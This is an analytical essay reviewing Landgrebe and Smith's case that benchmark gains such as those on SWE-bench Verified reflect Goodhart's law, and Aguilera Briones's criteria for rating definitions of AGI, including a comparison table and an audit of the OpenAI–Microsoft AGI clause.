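In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) think rising scores mostly show that developers have become good at optimizing for benchmarks. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on this benchmark. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model couldn't solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses unpublished code, leading models scored about 23 per cent at first, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified.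 Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the SWE-bench Pro problems are also longer and harder.

The two faults that OpenAI found affect scores in opposite directions. Memorized solutions make a model look better than it is, while flawed tests that rejected working repairs make it look worse. The audit therefore shows that the benchmark was unreliable, but doesn't by itself show how much the scores exaggerated ability.

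Optimizing for a test can also produce the ability it measures. Someone who practises only to pass a driving test usually becomes a better driver, but someone who memorizes one examiner's route may pass without being able to drive anywhere else. We have to test them on a different route to find out which has happened. In AI, that means using problems the developers haven't seen.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail such tests if testers keep the material secret, renew it continually and prevent developers from optimizing for it. They expect the results to show that machines can't cope with sequences that were missing from their training data. ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Astra's scores count against the prediction, because they are for games that ARC Prize doesn't publish and whose rules Astra had to learn while playing. The scores aren't decisive,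 because ARC Prize publishes other games from the benchmark, on which developers can practise, and hasn't continually replaced the hidden ones.

They also argue on theoretical grounds, without relying on benchmarks, that AGI is impossible. Human intelligence, they hold, comes from a complex system, and such systems are non-ergodic, meaning that an average over many cases may be a poor guide to how a single case develops over time. In their example, a gamble multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5 per cent a round, but a player who wins once and loses once turns 100 dollars into 90, and in the long run nearly everyone loses almost everything. Similarly, a system that learns from past data may have no guarantee of success when conditions change.

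A short program can model the gamble perfectly even though it is non-ergodic, so non-ergodicity alone doesn't prevent modelling. Landgrebe and Smith accept that their simple example doesn't extend to real complex systems. Their case depends on the further claim that nobody can adequately model a system as complicated as a person. They may be right that nobody can predict everything a particular brain will do, but a machine could be generally intelligent without reproducing any particular brain, just as two people can both be intelligent without behaving alike. People also have no guarantee that what they have learned will work in new conditions, so lacking one can't rule out intelligence.

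Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that failed benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible. A compromised test gives us no evidence of an ability, but that isn't evidence that the ability is absent.

### Judging the definitions themselves

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) assesses definitions of AGI rather than machines. Its method comes from design science, in which researchers build a tool for a practical purpose and evaluate how well it serves that purpose. Here the purpose is to settle public claims that AGI has arrived.

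The method groups definitions into five families according to what they count as an achievement: doing tasks better than people, replacing paid work, reaching a position on a grid of capabilities, matching the range of human mental abilities, or learning new skills efficiently. A sixth position denies that one shared definition is available or desirable. Aguilera Briones rates an example of each as high, partial or low on five criteria:

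- **Testability.** Could competent people agree on whether a system has met the definition?
- **Breadth.** Does it require competence across different fields, which nobody can adjust after seeing the results?
- **Autonomy.** Does it say whether a system must set its own goals?
- **Standard of comparison.** If it refers to humans, does it say which humans?
- **Stability.** Can people still interpret old results after a revision?

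A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from its verdicts, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change it. Aguilera Briones doesn't combine the ratings into a total, because that would hide the differences the method is supposed to reveal.

Aguilera Briones tried out the method on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence came from 2024 and 2025.

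| Family | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Is the claim right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better at tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, with a favourable choice of tasks |
| Replaces paid work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| Grid of capabilities (Levels of AGI) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
| Range of abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
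| Learning efficiency (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| No shared definition | Low | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Declines to answer |

The claim succeeds only under the family with the lowest ratings of the five. It also gains plausibility by mixing two definitions. It uses "a well-educated adult" as its standard, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but covers only tasks where the systems win. Their definition requires a system to match the adult across the whole range, and GPT-5 couldn't store memories at all. Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can settle the claim until its supporters specify the definition, the tasks and who decides, and that more evidence about the systems won't supply these.

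That conclusion is sound, but some of the ratings look debatable. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, devised the criteria and gave all the ratings, and acknowledges that independent raters might disagree. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues gets a high rating for testability, although they expect different graders to reach different totals. ARC-AGI also gets a high rating because it has a concrete benchmark. When the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, it was easy to agree that no system had passed. Astra has since scored 99.9 per cent on the next version, and ARC Prize still doesn't call it AGI. No score on the benchmark would now establish that a system is AGI, although a low score could still rule it out.

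High ratings also wouldn't make a definition correct, because the criteria measure how useful a definition is for settling disputes, and it could settle them wrongly. Someone could define AGI as reaching the adult median on a thousand English-language exams from many fields, never change the exams, state that the system needn't set its own goals, and specify exactly which adults count. That definition might do well on all five criteria, yet the brilliant physicist who reads only Mandarin would fail it.

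The audit addresses a conflict of interest, which no test score can resolve. By Aguilera Briones's account, Microsoft's original agreement with OpenAI let OpenAI make the initial decision about whether AGI had arrived, although it had a financial interest in the answer. The companies added the independent panel in October 2025 and changed the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and the remaining payments no longer depend on technological milestones. The public documents don't give the companies' reasons.
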